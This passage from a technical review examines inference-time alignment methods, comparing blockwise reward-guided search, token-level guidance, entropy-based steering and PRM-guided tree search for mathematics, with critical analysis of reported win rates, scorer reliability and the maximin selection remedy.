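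The sampling is only approximate, because a few dozen updates are too few to guarantee convergence and the intermediate states are mixtures of words that neither model saw in training. The reward does not account for all of the improvement. Without the reward model, the procedure still lowered the 1B model's harmful rate from 66.0% to 19.6%, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to wider exploration from the random updates.

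With the 1B model, ARGS produced fewer harmful responses than best-of-64, although its average reward was lower (−8.76 against −7.16). The refusal-phrase experiment suggests a possible reason. Best-of-64 needs at least one safe response among its samples, whereas token-by-token guidance only has to steer the first few words towards a refusal, which the base model will then complete.

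## Block-by-block guidance that searches hardest at the start

If the opening largely determines the rest of a response, a procedure with limited computation should perhaps use most of it there. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* with blockwise selection, which keeps the best of several candidates for each block. They used blocks of a few dozen tokens and drew the most candidates for the first block.

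### Dividing a fixed budget among blocks

The method simplifies the acceptance rule of CARDS, the resampling method that Rashid and colleagues used as a baseline. Write $y^{(k)}$ for the response up to the end of block $k$. The base model proposes a block, and CARDS accepts it with probability

$$\min\Big(1,\;e^{(r(x,y^{(k)})-\tau_k)/\beta}\Big),$$

where $\tau_k$ is a threshold. A block that reaches the threshold always passes. With $\beta=0.5$, a block that falls one point short passes 14% of the time, and otherwise the base model proposes another. After a set number of failed attempts, $T$, the procedure takes the best candidate so far. The threshold rises with length, so an opening has to meet a lower standard than a nearly complete response.

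If $\beta$ is close to zero and the threshold is out of reach, every attempt fails. The procedure then always draws $T$ candidates and keeps the best, which is the blockwise best-of-K selection that Mudgal and colleagues used in Controlled Decoding. Quamar and colleagues start from this limit and replace the constant $T$ with a schedule. With $m$ blocks, block $i$ gets $\alpha_i$ candidates, subject to

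$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\alpha_i = mT.$$

For dialogue and film reviews, they used four blocks of 32 tokens and a total of 120 candidates. An even split gives each block 30. Their exponential decay schedule gives the blocks 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates, and a gentler linear one gives them 42, 34, 26 and 18. Growth schedules reverse these numbers. Each schedule generates 3,840 tokens, the same number as in 30 complete responses of 128 tokens, so best-of-30 is the natural comparison.

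This budget leaves out the compute used for scoring. Scoring takes little compute in dialogue, where the scorer has only 0.3 billion parameters. In mathematics, the scorer has 7 billion parameters, about as many as the base models. If it reprocesses the whole prefix for every candidate, it handles 2.5 times as many tokens under an even split as under best-of-30, and 1.7 times as many under exponential decay.

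The scorers also differ from the one in Controlled Decoding, which learned to predict future reward. Quamar and colleagues call theirs process reward models, but the dialogue scorer is a general reward model trained on human preferences. It rates the text generated so far, as the scorer in ARGS does.

### Most of the gain comes from the blocks

Quamar and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. GPT-4.1 compared each guided response with an unguided one from the same model and had to pick a winner, so a win rate of 50% means guidance made no difference. The table averages the win rates over the eight models, and its decay and growth columns each combine three schedules.

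| Task | Best-of-30 | Growth | Even split | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH dialogue, judged on harmlessness | 70.5% | 72.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% |
| HarmfulQA, harmful questions | 79.1% | 83.3% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| IMDb, positive film reviews | 80.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.4% |

Working in blocks with an even split scores 4 to 8 points higher than best-of-30, while favouring the early blocks (decay) adds only 1.2 to 1.6 more. The overall gain was largest for Mistral-7B in mathematics, where the win rate rose from 53.7% with best-of-30 to 74.3% with an even split and 77.2% with decay.

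The extra gain from decay is hard to separate from noise. The quadratic decay schedule gives the blocks 60, 36, 16 and 8 candidates, almost the same as the exponential one, so the two should perform almost identically. But their average win rates are 63.3% and 67.9% in mathematics, and 83.6% and 95.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B on HarmfulQA. Growth schedules have a larger effect, scoring 3 to 5 points below an even split on every task. The results are therefore stronger evidence that searching less at the start hurts than that searching more there helps. A beam search version on four models gave a wider spread on HH, with 82.2% for decay, 78.7% for an even split and 75.0% for growth.

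The mathematics figures measure GPT-4.1's preferences, not accuracy. When both solutions were correct, GPT-4.1 had instructions to prefer longer answers with numbered steps. The scorer also used numbered steps to find the points to rate, so a preference for that format could explain part of the gain. Even with decay, three of the models had win rates below 50%, and Pythia-6.9B's was 19%. Taken at face value, guidance made their solutions worse. Quamar and colleagues blame these models' weak reasoning, but that should affect guided and unguided solutions alike. A more likely cause is that some models rarely number their steps, which leaves the scorer with little to rate.

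With decay, the small models beat an unguided Llama with 405 billion parameters on 71% to 85% of HH prompts, but GPT-4.1 judged only harmlessness. The method also beat DPO fine-tuning by 6.3 points on one model and 1.3 on another, but the DPO run was short and covered only a quarter of the training data.

### Why early blocks might deserve more candidates

Quamar and colleagues support their schedule with two measurements from 50 HH prompts. One is the variance of the candidates' scores, which fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. When scores vary more, the best of many candidates stands further above the average, so an extra candidate helps more in the first block.

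This argument supports only a mild preference for early blocks, because the best score rises slowly with the number of candidates. For normally distributed scores, going from 32 candidates to 64 raises the expected maximum from 2.07 to 2.34 standard deviations. If the gains from the blocks add up and the third block's variance is midway between its neighbours', the linear decay schedule gains 0.4% over an even split, exponential decay loses 3% and exponential growth loses 11%. If exponential decay is in fact better than an even split, something besides variance must explain it.

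The other measurement is how well partial scores predict final ones. The Pearson correlation between them rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. At a tau of 0.42, partial and final scores rank a random pair of responses in the same order 71% of the time.

These figures show that scores of openings are informative, but with decay the method draws the most candidates at the start, where the score is least reliable. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between prompts, whereas the method only compares candidates for the same prompt. The later correlations are less surprising, since three quarters of the text is already in place after the third block. Both scores also come from the same reward model, so a bias that affects partial and complete responses alike would raise the correlation.

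In the two-opening example, searching hardest at the start is the wrong choice. Suppose the procedure can draw 32 pieces of text in total and ranks the openings by expected value. With 24 openings and 8 endings, it practically always keeps A and averages a reward of 5.99. With one opening and 31 endings, it gets B half the time and averages 8.0. More search at the start makes the procedure follow the scorer's ranking of openings more closely, which helps only if that ranking is right.

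### What block size changes

Block-by-block guidance is the same as token-by-token guidance when each block is one token, and the same as best-of-N when one block covers the whole response. A simple model shows why sizes in between can beat best-of-N on the same budget. Suppose the reward is the sum of independent, normally distributed contributions of equal variance from $m$ blocks, and the scorer measures each contribution exactly. The best of 30 complete responses is on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of 30 for each block gains 2.04 standard deviations of that block's contribution, each of which is $1/\sqrt m$ of the whole reward's standard deviation. Over $m$ blocks, this adds up to $2.04\,\sqrt m$ standard deviations of the whole reward. With four blocks the gain is 4.09, which best-of-N could match only with nearly 30,000 responses.

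If the scores correlate with the true contributions at $\rho$, the gain falls to $2.04\,\rho\sqrt m$. Four blocks then beat a perfectly scored best-of-30 only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Smaller blocks lower the required correlation but usually also lower the actual one, because a few words are a weaker guide to the outcome than a paragraph is. The model also assumes that blocks contribute independently, so it leaves out openings that score well but lead to poor responses.

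Smaller blocks also move the text further from the base model. Choosing the best of $N$ candidates adds at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$ to the KL divergence. This upper bound is 2.4 for best-of-30 and 9.7 for four blocks with 30 candidates each. It is 8.7 for the exponential decay schedule, which is slightly more conservative than an even split by this measure.

Where a block ends can matter as much as its length. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) guided a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through competition mathematics problems, drawing five candidates per block. By default, a block ended at a blank line, which usually separates reasoning steps.

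| End of block | Blocks per solution | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blank line | 7.2 | 79.9% |
| Every 128 tokens | 4.9 | 77.2% |
| Every 64 tokens | 9.3 | 73.0% |

Accuracy without guidance was 68.5%, so guidance helped even with badly placed cuts. Natural boundaries scored higher than both fixed intervals, though they produced an intermediate number of blocks, which suggests that the number of blocks isn't all that matters. The scorer had learned from complete steps, whereas a fixed interval can cut an equation in half. The advantage of natural boundaries over 128-token blocks is small compared with the default setting's standard deviation of 1.7 points across runs, but the drop with 64-token blocks is clear.

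In general question answering, where responses have no obvious steps, where blocks ended mattered less. Ending them at both sentences and paragraphs scored 0.671 for helpfulness, compared with 0.662 for sentences alone and 0.646 for paragraphs alone.

Stopping and restarting generation can make the text worse even when no selection is involved. Without using a scorer, Shen and colleagues fed the text so far back into the model after each block, and the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.580 to 0.469. They suggest that feeding text back in can change how it is split into tokens near the block boundary. Carrying the model's stored internal state from block to block restored the score to 0.575 and made guided generation about four times faster. Restarting did not harm solutions to mathematics problems.

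They also tested how much random errors matter by ignoring the scorer at half of the steps and picking a candidate at random. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 75.0%, still well above the unguided figure, so in this task the model could often still reach a correct solution after a random choice. A scorer with a consistent bias could do more harm than these random errors.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* compares methods that select text in units of different sizes, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and one reward model. The safety column gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response in a deliberately difficult test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness. MMLU-Pro is a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and the last column gives the time taken to answer 100 of them.

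| Method | Unit | Harmful | Helpfulness | MMLU-Pro | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | – |
| ARGS | Token | 43.1% | 8.12 | 51.4% | 1,455 |
| Chunk-level beam search | Block | 34.9% | 8.39 | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| CARDS | Block | 35.6% | 8.41 | 50.3% | 528 |
| Best-of-64 | Response | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 1,293 |

The block methods were about as safe as best-of-64 and clearly safer than token-by-token guidance, but neither matched best-of-64 on helpfulness or accuracy. The main advantage of CARDS was speed. It stops drawing candidates as soon as a block passes the threshold, so its effort depends on how hard the threshold is to reach, wherever the block occurs. Quamar and colleagues instead fix the effort for each position in advance.

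The accuracy of best-of-N, which scores only complete responses, rose and then fell on MMLU-Pro as the number of responses increased from 2 to 48. The reward of the chosen response kept rising even as accuracy fell, which suggests the same systematic scoring errors that hurt wide beams.

### Judging a response from its first part

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that early judgement is often enough. They cut both responses in each preference pair to the same fraction of their length and trained reward models on the shortened pairs. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The table shows overall scores by the share of each response kept for training.

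| Training data | 100% | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP, written by people | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Keeping only half of each response barely hurt results on any dataset and improved them on one. The effect was at least as strong in SHP, where people wrote the responses, as in the first three datasets, where language models wrote them. It therefore seems to reflect how responses are built, and not just the tendency of language models to continue as they began.

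The stable totals do not mean that the model learned the same preferences from the shortened data, because scores in individual categories changed greatly in opposite directions. With 40% of the Skywork data, the score on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while the score on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. One would expect the reverse if openings determine the quality of conversation and late steps determine the quality of reasoning. Perhaps the model mainly learned misleading cues from the later parts of long solutions, or the benchmark's correct and incorrect solutions also differ in style.

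The experiment also differs from judging a prefix during generation, because the reward models were trained on shortened responses but tested on complete ones. The result shows that a model can learn what people prefer from openings, but not that an opening reveals which response will turn out better. The more relevant test for that question scored shortened pairs using the preferences implied by a DPO-trained model. Agreement with the human labels was already high for short prefixes and kept rising as the prefixes grew.

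How early the 40% point falls also depends on the length of the full response. Forty per cent of a 500-token response is 200 tokens, more than the longest dialogue response that Quamar and colleagues allowed. The 40% point also can't be identified during generation, because the final length isn't known yet. Cutting two responses at the same fraction leaves the longer one longer, so a reward model can still learn a preference for length. With prefixes of equal length, Xie and colleagues found only weak agreement with human preferences.

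Qi, Qiu and colleagues next asked whether a tuned model matters mainly at the start of a response. They took a Llama 3 model tuned with DPO and the same model before that tuning. The tuned model wrote the first $t$ tokens and the untuned one wrote the rest. In another version, the tuned model chose a token only where the two models' predictions differed by more than a set KL divergence. The baseline blended the two models at every token:

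$$\pi_{\text{mix}} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{a},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the untuned model and $a$ sets the strength. On 1,000 instructions, both methods gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than blending did. The difference between the models was largest in the first tokens and then shrank, as it does after safety training.

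This works because the untuned model can continue well from a good opening, unlike the base model after opening B in the two-opening example. The test also measured quality with a reward model from the same project as the tuned model, so it would not detect faults both models share.

The researchers warn that training on shortened responses "only improves the performance on metrics" and may move models further from human values. Their concern is that if the training data and the benchmark both reward good openings, a model can improve on both without improving the rest of its responses. The measured gains from DPO were small. On a test of general helpfulness, training on full responses raised the win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%, and training on half of each response raised it to 25.2%. Training on a quarter lowered it slightly, to 21.1%.

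Tasks whose quality depends on the ending would show the difference. Quamar and colleagues mention a plot twist in a story and the final return statement in a program. Other examples are a long proof with a wrong last step and a report that cites a made-up source in its final section. The cleanest test would use pairs of responses that are identical for the first 40% and differ afterwards. A judge that reads only the opening would score 50% on such pairs, so a higher score would show some ability to judge the rest.

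### Importance by position or by uncertainty

Early tokens may matter only because the base model often has several plausible ways to begin. In that case, guidance should act wherever the model is uncertain and not just at the start. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared the two rules. Their method measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

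$$H=-\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\log\pi_0(a\mid s),$$

and applies guidance only where $H$ exceeds a threshold. Elsewhere, the base model chooses the token alone. The best threshold was usually about 1.0, the entropy of an even choice among 2.7 tokens.

The tests also covered guiding only the first tokens, guiding at random positions, and guiding where the model's attention reached further back in the text. They used two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Guiding by entropy gave the best results at nearly every guidance rate. Guiding only the first tokens did about as well on harmful requests at low rates, but it soon stopped improving as the rate rose, and on ordinary instructions it got worse.

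This pattern arises because uncertain tokens cluster near the start on harmful requests but are spread much more evenly on ordinary instructions. A rule based on position therefore finds most of them on harmful requests, but the harmlessness results of Quamar and colleagues may not carry over to helpfulness. Their HH test cannot settle this because GPT-4.1 judged only how harmless the responses were.

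Selective guidance saved computation more reliably than it improved quality. Guiding about 20% of tokens was usually enough to match best-of-8. But on harmful requests, guiding every token produced slightly higher rewards than selective guidance in all three models that Hu and colleagues checked with a second judge. On ordinary instructions, selective guidance did better in two of the three.

They also found that scores from prefix scorers trained in the usual way, like CD-FUDGE, varied at the beginning of a response and then became almost flat. A procedure that relies on such a scorer can gain little from guiding later tokens, even if those tokens matter, so claims about early tokens need care.

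Some flattening is correct, because the expected reward should stop changing once the outcome is settled. To test whether the scorers were missing real problems, Hu and colleagues inserted a nonsense phrase at different points in the response. For one Qwen model, the usual scorer rated the phrase 5.2 standard deviations below the rest of the response when it came first, but only 1.2 to 1.7 below when it came later. An alternative scorer, whose scores only had to match the final reward on average over all tokens, rated the later phrases 4.5 to 4.8 below. It also guided generation better, raising the average reward on ordinary instructions from 3.13 to 5.53.

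The insertion test doesn't show that the alternative scores estimate expected reward better. Nonsense in the middle of a response also lowers the expected reward of every longer prefix, so a perfect scorer's scores would stay low afterwards and the phrase would stand out less. The alternative training also constrains only an average, which leaves individual prefix scores undetermined, much as training on whole responses does. It seems to produce scores that are closer to a rating of the local text, which happened to be more useful here.

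Where entropy is high, the method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* instead uses the gradient of the reward model to pick a token that should raise the reward. It inserts that token and lets the base model continue to the next high-entropy point. It tries several versions of each segment and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the comparison above, this lowered the share of harmful responses to 26.2%, against 34.3% for best-of-64, and raised MMLU-Pro accuracy to 54.0%. It was also faster on MMLU-Pro, at 367 minutes.

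Most of the benefit came from a small share of tokens. On 100 harmful requests, inserting tokens at 6.3% of positions left 38% of responses harmful. That share fell to 26% when the rate was 9.7%, and to 25% when it was 16.2%. The experiment did not test inserting tokens by position, so it supports selective guidance but does not show that uncertainty is the best way to choose where to insert tokens. The choice of token also mattered, since the harmful share rose to 38% when the base model wrote the candidate segments without the gradient's help.

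Uncertainty is still an imperfect guide to importance. A choice between "big" and "large" can have high entropy and no consequences. A safety-trained model may be almost certain to begin a refusal with "I", so that token has low entropy even though the rest of the response depends on it. In the two-opening example, a threshold of 1.0 would skip both the choice between A and B, which has an entropy of 0.69, and the choice of ending.

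The amount of guidance needed at a step depends on how much the soft value differs between the possible next tokens. If all the options have the same soft value, the exact rule leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged, even when the model's entropy is high. The KL divergence between the exact rule and the base model directly measures how much the rule steers at each step. In the two-opening example, about three quarters of the total divergence falls at the ending and a quarter at the opening, so most of the steering can come later even when the opening decides which rewards are reachable. Entropy is a convenient substitute for this divergence because computing it requires no estimate of future reward.

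### When a model settles its answer

Guidance might also depend on when the model itself settles on an answer, which can happen before the answer appears in the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured this in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model had to write a few lines and end with a verdict, for example on whether the sum of four numbers was even. At each token before the verdict, the researchers computed

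$$\delta=\log P(\text{yes}\mid s)-\log P(\text{no}\mid s),$$

where the probabilities are those of continuing the prefix $s$ directly with each verdict. They counted the answer as settled from the first point at which the model favoured its eventual verdict by at least $e^2$, or 7.4 to 1, and never switched afterwards.

On the even-or-odd question, the verdict became readable at token 43 on average but had settled about 17 tokens earlier, more than halfway through the response. On the question of which of two sums was larger, it became readable at about token 37 but had settled 31 tokens earlier, almost at the start. The same model can settle early or late depending on the task, so a schedule that concentrates search on the first few tokens would suit the comparison task better than the even-or-odd one.

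The model answered 84.4% of the comparison questions correctly, but in eight of the wrong responses it had settled on the wrong verdict about 19 tokens before stating it. Guidance that begins after this point has to overcome the higher probability the model already assigns to that verdict. If the wrong verdict is 7.4 times as likely as the right one, the right one needs a score advantage of $2\beta$ to become equally likely.

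A procedure can't use this measurement directly to time its interventions, because the measurement requires knowing that the model will not switch later. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues altered the model's internal state to shift $\delta$, the preference moved but the final verdict did not reliably change. The early preference may therefore predict the verdict without causing it. The tasks were also very simple, and the model always output its most probable token, so the timing could differ in longer reasoning or with random sampling.

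## Step-by-step search for mathematical solutions

Most math benchmark problems have a single correct answer, so a program can check a finished solution without a human judge or a second reward model. Researchers can also test an unfinished solution by having the base model complete it many times and checking whether any completion is correct. This lets them count how often a search discards an unfinished solution that could have led to a correct answer, which is much harder for dialogue.

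Token-by-token guidance with a reward model trained on whole responses lowered accuracy on mathematical problems. The searches below mostly use process reward models (PRMs) instead. Some PRM training labels come from people who mark each step as correct or incorrect, and others come from completing the solution several times from that step and checking the answers. The two kinds can disagree, because a correct step may not lead to a correct answer and a later step may repair an incorrect one. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) proposes scoring prefixes by their usefulness instead of their correctness.

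### Guided search against best-of-8

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared several search methods on 23 sets of problems, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model and the PRM released alongside it as the scorer. Best-of-8 generated eight solutions and kept the one whose last step had the highest score. Greedy step choice generated 6 or 20 candidates for each step and kept the best. Beam search kept four prefixes at a time. Best-first search repeatedly extended the highest-scoring unfinished prefix, however short, and never discarded a prefix.

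The table gives average accuracy over the 23 sets. The p-values come from a paired test against best-of-8.

| Method | Accuracy | p-value | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | – | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 0.19 | 210 |
| Greedy, 6 candidates | 71.6% | 0.043 | 56 |
| Majority vote of 8 solutions | 71.4% | 0.010 | 82 |
| Greedy, 20 candidates | 71.2% | 0.039 | 187 |
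| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 0.99 | 894 |
| Best-first search | 46.0% | below 0.001 | 652 |

Beam search used about two and a half times as many tokens as best-of-8, but the difference in their accuracy is not statistically significant. Greedy search is significantly worse, but only by 1.1 to 1.5 points, and p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence when a study compares this many methods. With six candidates, greedy search used fewer tokens than best-of-8. Raising the number of candidates to 20 more than tripled its token use without improving its accuracy.

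Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a step by the solutions that follow from it, has the same average as the weaker greedy search but a p-value close to 1. This is because of a single set of science questions, on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 scored 74.0%. On the other 22 sets, it averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 72.6% of best-of-8, using eleven times as much compute.

Best-first search failed in a different way. It never commits to one prefix, so it can use up its budget before it finishes a solution. It reached an answer in only 52.7% of cases, probably because short prefixes often scored higher than long ones and the search kept returning to them.

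At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 79.8% of the problems. Best-of-8 therefore failed on about 7% of the problems even though the base model had written a correct solution, because the PRM ranked a wrong one higher.

### Scores at different distances from the end

Cinquin and colleagues also measured how well the score of a prefix predicts whether the finished solution is correct. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They measured distance from the end, and the scores furthest from it were the weakest, so their phrase "degrades with reasoning depth" does not mean that scores become less reliable as a solution grows. A search therefore tends to make its earliest choices using the least informative scores.

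Some of the decline would occur even with a perfect scorer. Suppose the scorer gives each prefix its exact probability of ending in a correct answer, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9. Its scores would then have a correlation of only 0.25 with the outcome, because the outcome still depends on steps the model has not yet written. Near the end of a solution, the outcome is nearly settled, so a perfect scorer would have a correlation close to 1. This PRM's correlation of 0.5 near the end is therefore stronger evidence against it than its correlation of 0.37 ten steps earlier.

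The comparison also mixes different problems. Solutions averaged 9.7 steps, so a prefix ten steps from the end comes from a longer-than-average solution, and probably from a harder problem. The PRM was more accurate on the two problem sets that supplied its training data than on the others. That advantage disappeared about 30 steps from the end, where the correlation was low for both groups.

### How often a search discards viable prefixes

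A prefix is viable if a correct complete solution can still follow it. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a viable prefix has a best-completion value of 1, in the sense used for the two-opening example. Nearly every prefix is viable by this definition if the length limit leaves enough room, because a model can write "that was wrong, let me start again" after almost any mistake.

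In practice, researchers count a prefix as viable if the base model has a reasonable chance of finishing it correctly. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, completed each prefix 4 times for grade-school problems and 16 times for competition problems, and called it viable if any completion was correct. This test misses some viable prefixes. If the base model succeeds from a prefix 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that all 16 attempts fail.

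They applied this test to beam searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. A value model scored the candidates by estimating the probability of reaching a correct answer from each prefix. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and problem set, the candidates at some step included viable prefixes but the search kept none of them. These selection failures were most common when few of the candidates were viable. In the remaining failed searches, the base model had produced no viable candidate at some step.

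Yu and colleagues also compared beam search with independent sampling, counting a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions was correct. On grade-school problems, PRM-guided search beat sampling by more than 20 points when each method produced one finished solution, but trailed by about 5 points when each produced 32. On competition problems, search with the value model fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The deficit at 32 solutions grew with difficulty. For DeepSeekMath 7B, it was 3.1 points on the easiest competition problems and 23.9 on the hardest.

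The search's early lead looks smaller when the methods are compared by how much text they generated. The search drew eight candidate steps for every prefix it kept, so one guided solution required roughly as much text as eight independent ones. The deficit at 32 solutions partly reflects the counting method, which favours a varied set. A user who wants a single answer still has to pick one of the 32, and Cinquin and colleagues' results show that a PRM often picks badly. The comparison is most relevant where a checker can test every solution, as with formal proofs.

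### Lucky errors among many candidates

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses why a search discards viable prefixes even when the scorer rates them higher on average. Each score is the prefix's true value plus a systematic bias and random noise, and the search picks the prefix with the highest score. When there are many non-viable candidates, one of them is likely to have an unusually large positive error, which can lift its score above those of the viable prefixes.

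Their bound covers the greedy search, which keeps one prefix per step. Let $n_v$ be the number of viable candidates and $n_u$ the number of non-viable ones. Assume that the noise in each score is independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between a viable and a non-viable candidate before noise, measured in noise standard deviations. Then

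$$P(\text{the search picks a non-viable prefix}) \;\ge\; \max_a\; \Phi(a)^{n_v}\Big[1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{n_u}\Big],$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $a$.

The proof uses a cutoff $a$ standard deviations above the best viable candidate's score before noise. All viable candidates score below this cutoff with probability at least $\Phi(a)^{n_v}$, and at least one non-viable candidate scores above it with probability at least $1-\Phi(a+\gamma)^{n_u}$. If both happen, a non-viable candidate has the highest score. Because the errors are independent, the probability of this outcome is at least the product of the two bounds, and one can choose $a$ to make that product as large as possible.

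With 16 candidates, 2 of them viable, and a gap of one standard deviation, the best cutoff is $a\approx0.45$. The two factors are then 0.45 and 0.66, so the search fails at least 30% of the time. The actual risk is higher. It is 56% if every viable candidate is exactly one standard deviation better than every non-viable one, and smaller gaps would raise it further. Even this noisy score is much better than a random choice, which would fail 87.5% of the time.

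A search must avoid this mistake at every step. If $\delta_t$ is a lower bound on the risk at step $t$, whatever happened before, the chance of still having a viable prefix after $T$ steps satisfies

$$P(\text{still viable after } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\delta_t).$$

With $\delta_t=0.30$ at every step, which describes a very hard problem, only 2.8% of searches survive ten steps. In Cinquin and colleagues' study, greedy solutions averaged about nine steps and 71.6% were correct, which corresponds to a loss of about 4% per step if the risk is constant. The average loss cannot have been much higher, because a correct answer requires every prefix leading to it to be viable. Problems differ widely, though, and the same average could come from many easy problems and a few on which the search nearly always fails.

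The base model may also propose no viable steps. If each candidate has a one-in-eight chance of being viable, a set of 16 contains no viable ones 12% of the time. Drawing more candidates reduces this risk but also adds non-viable ones. Joo and Klabjan conclude that drawing more candidates may not solve the problem, but it does help if the proportion of viable ones stays the same. With 8 viable and 56 non-viable candidates, the failure rate in the example falls from 56% to 43%.

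Joo and Klabjan assume that noise is largest at the first step and never increases afterwards, which is consistent with the correlations that Cinquin and colleagues measured. Under this assumption, the first choice is the riskiest if the mix of candidates and the gap in true value are the same at each step. Joo and Klabjan say in their abstract that spuriously high scores become more likely with depth, but the result they prove is that more steps give the search more chances to fail.

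### Errors that candidates share

The calculation depends on assuming independent normal noise, which describes a PRM's errors poorly because the same PRM scores every candidate. If it overrates one wrong argument, it will probably overrate a paraphrase of that argument too, and when a search draws 16 candidates from the same prefix, many of them may be close to paraphrases.

Shared errors can make the greedy search safer. Suppose the 14 non-viable candidates form two groups of seven paraphrases, and each group shares one error. There are then only two chances of a lucky error, so the bound falls from 0.30 to 0.07.

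They also remove much of the benefit of a wider beam. A search that keeps four prefixes loses every viable one only if at least four non-viable candidates outscore all the viable ones. With independent errors, this is much less likely than a single lucky error, and the bound for a beam of four is about 0.07. At that rate, ten steps still fail about half the time, compared with 97%. With the two groups of paraphrases, a beam of four has the same bound as the greedy search, because one lucky group can fill all four places.

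Consistent with this, Yu and colleagues found that keeping more prefixes at the first step narrowed the gap between the value model's selection and a perfect selection, but a large gap remained even with 16 prefixes.

The benefit of more candidates also depends on how the noise is distributed. More candidates helped in the calculation above because extremely large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. If large errors are much more common, the highest score in a big pool depends almost entirely on luck, and the search does little better than a random choice, which would fail 87.5% of the time in the example.

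Errors may also persist from one step to the next. In their experiments, Joo and Klabjan score a prefix by averaging the PRM's scores for all its steps, so an overrated step still raises the average at later steps. A wrong prefix that enters the beam by luck may therefore stay there for several steps.

### Maximin selection

Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep prefixes that score well but are unlikely to share an error. From the candidates at each step, it picks the set $S$ of a fixed size that maximises

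$$\sum_{i\in S}s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i,j\in S}K_{ij}}\,.$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of prefix $i$, and $K_{ij}$ measures the similarity of prefixes $i$ and $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the PRM's internal representations. $B$ sets how large the PRM's errors might be. The first term alone gives ordinary beam search.

The second term is the largest total error the set could contain, assuming similar prefixes have similar errors. Subtracting it gives the set's worst-case total value. The method is called maximin because it maximises this minimum.

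For example, suppose a beam has room for two of three prefixes, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. The first two are near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third. With $B=0.3$, the first two have a total score of 1.78 and a penalty of $0.3\sqrt{3.8}=0.58$, which leaves 1.20. The first and third have a total of 1.70 and a penalty of $0.3\sqrt{2.2}=0.44$, which leaves 1.26. Maximin keeps the second pair, so the search still has an alternative if the PRM has scored the argument shared by the near-copies too high.

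This remedy does not follow from the bound. If errors were fully independent, similarity would not help identify which prefixes share an error, so there would be no reason to penalise it. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that the noise model covers only the lucky-error calculation, and they treat shared errors separately.

They tested the method with two small base models and a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. Each method could keep 16 or 64 solutions in parallel. The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH-500).

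| Base model and method | GSM8K, 16 | GSM8K, 64 | MATH-500, 16 | MATH-500, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, best-of-N | 87.3% | 88.4% | 75.2% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, beam search | 87.4% | 87.5% | 72.4% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maximin | 88.9% | 89.3% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, best-of-N | 89.3% | 89.6% | 63.4% | 65.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, beam search | 88.9% | 91.4% | 63.2% | 66.4% |
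| Phi-3.5-mini, maximin | 89.8% | 91.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |

Maximin outperformed best-of-N in all eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, and beam search in seven. Many of the individual differences are too small to establish on 500 problems, but the pattern is consistent. Maximin added less than 1% to the running time.

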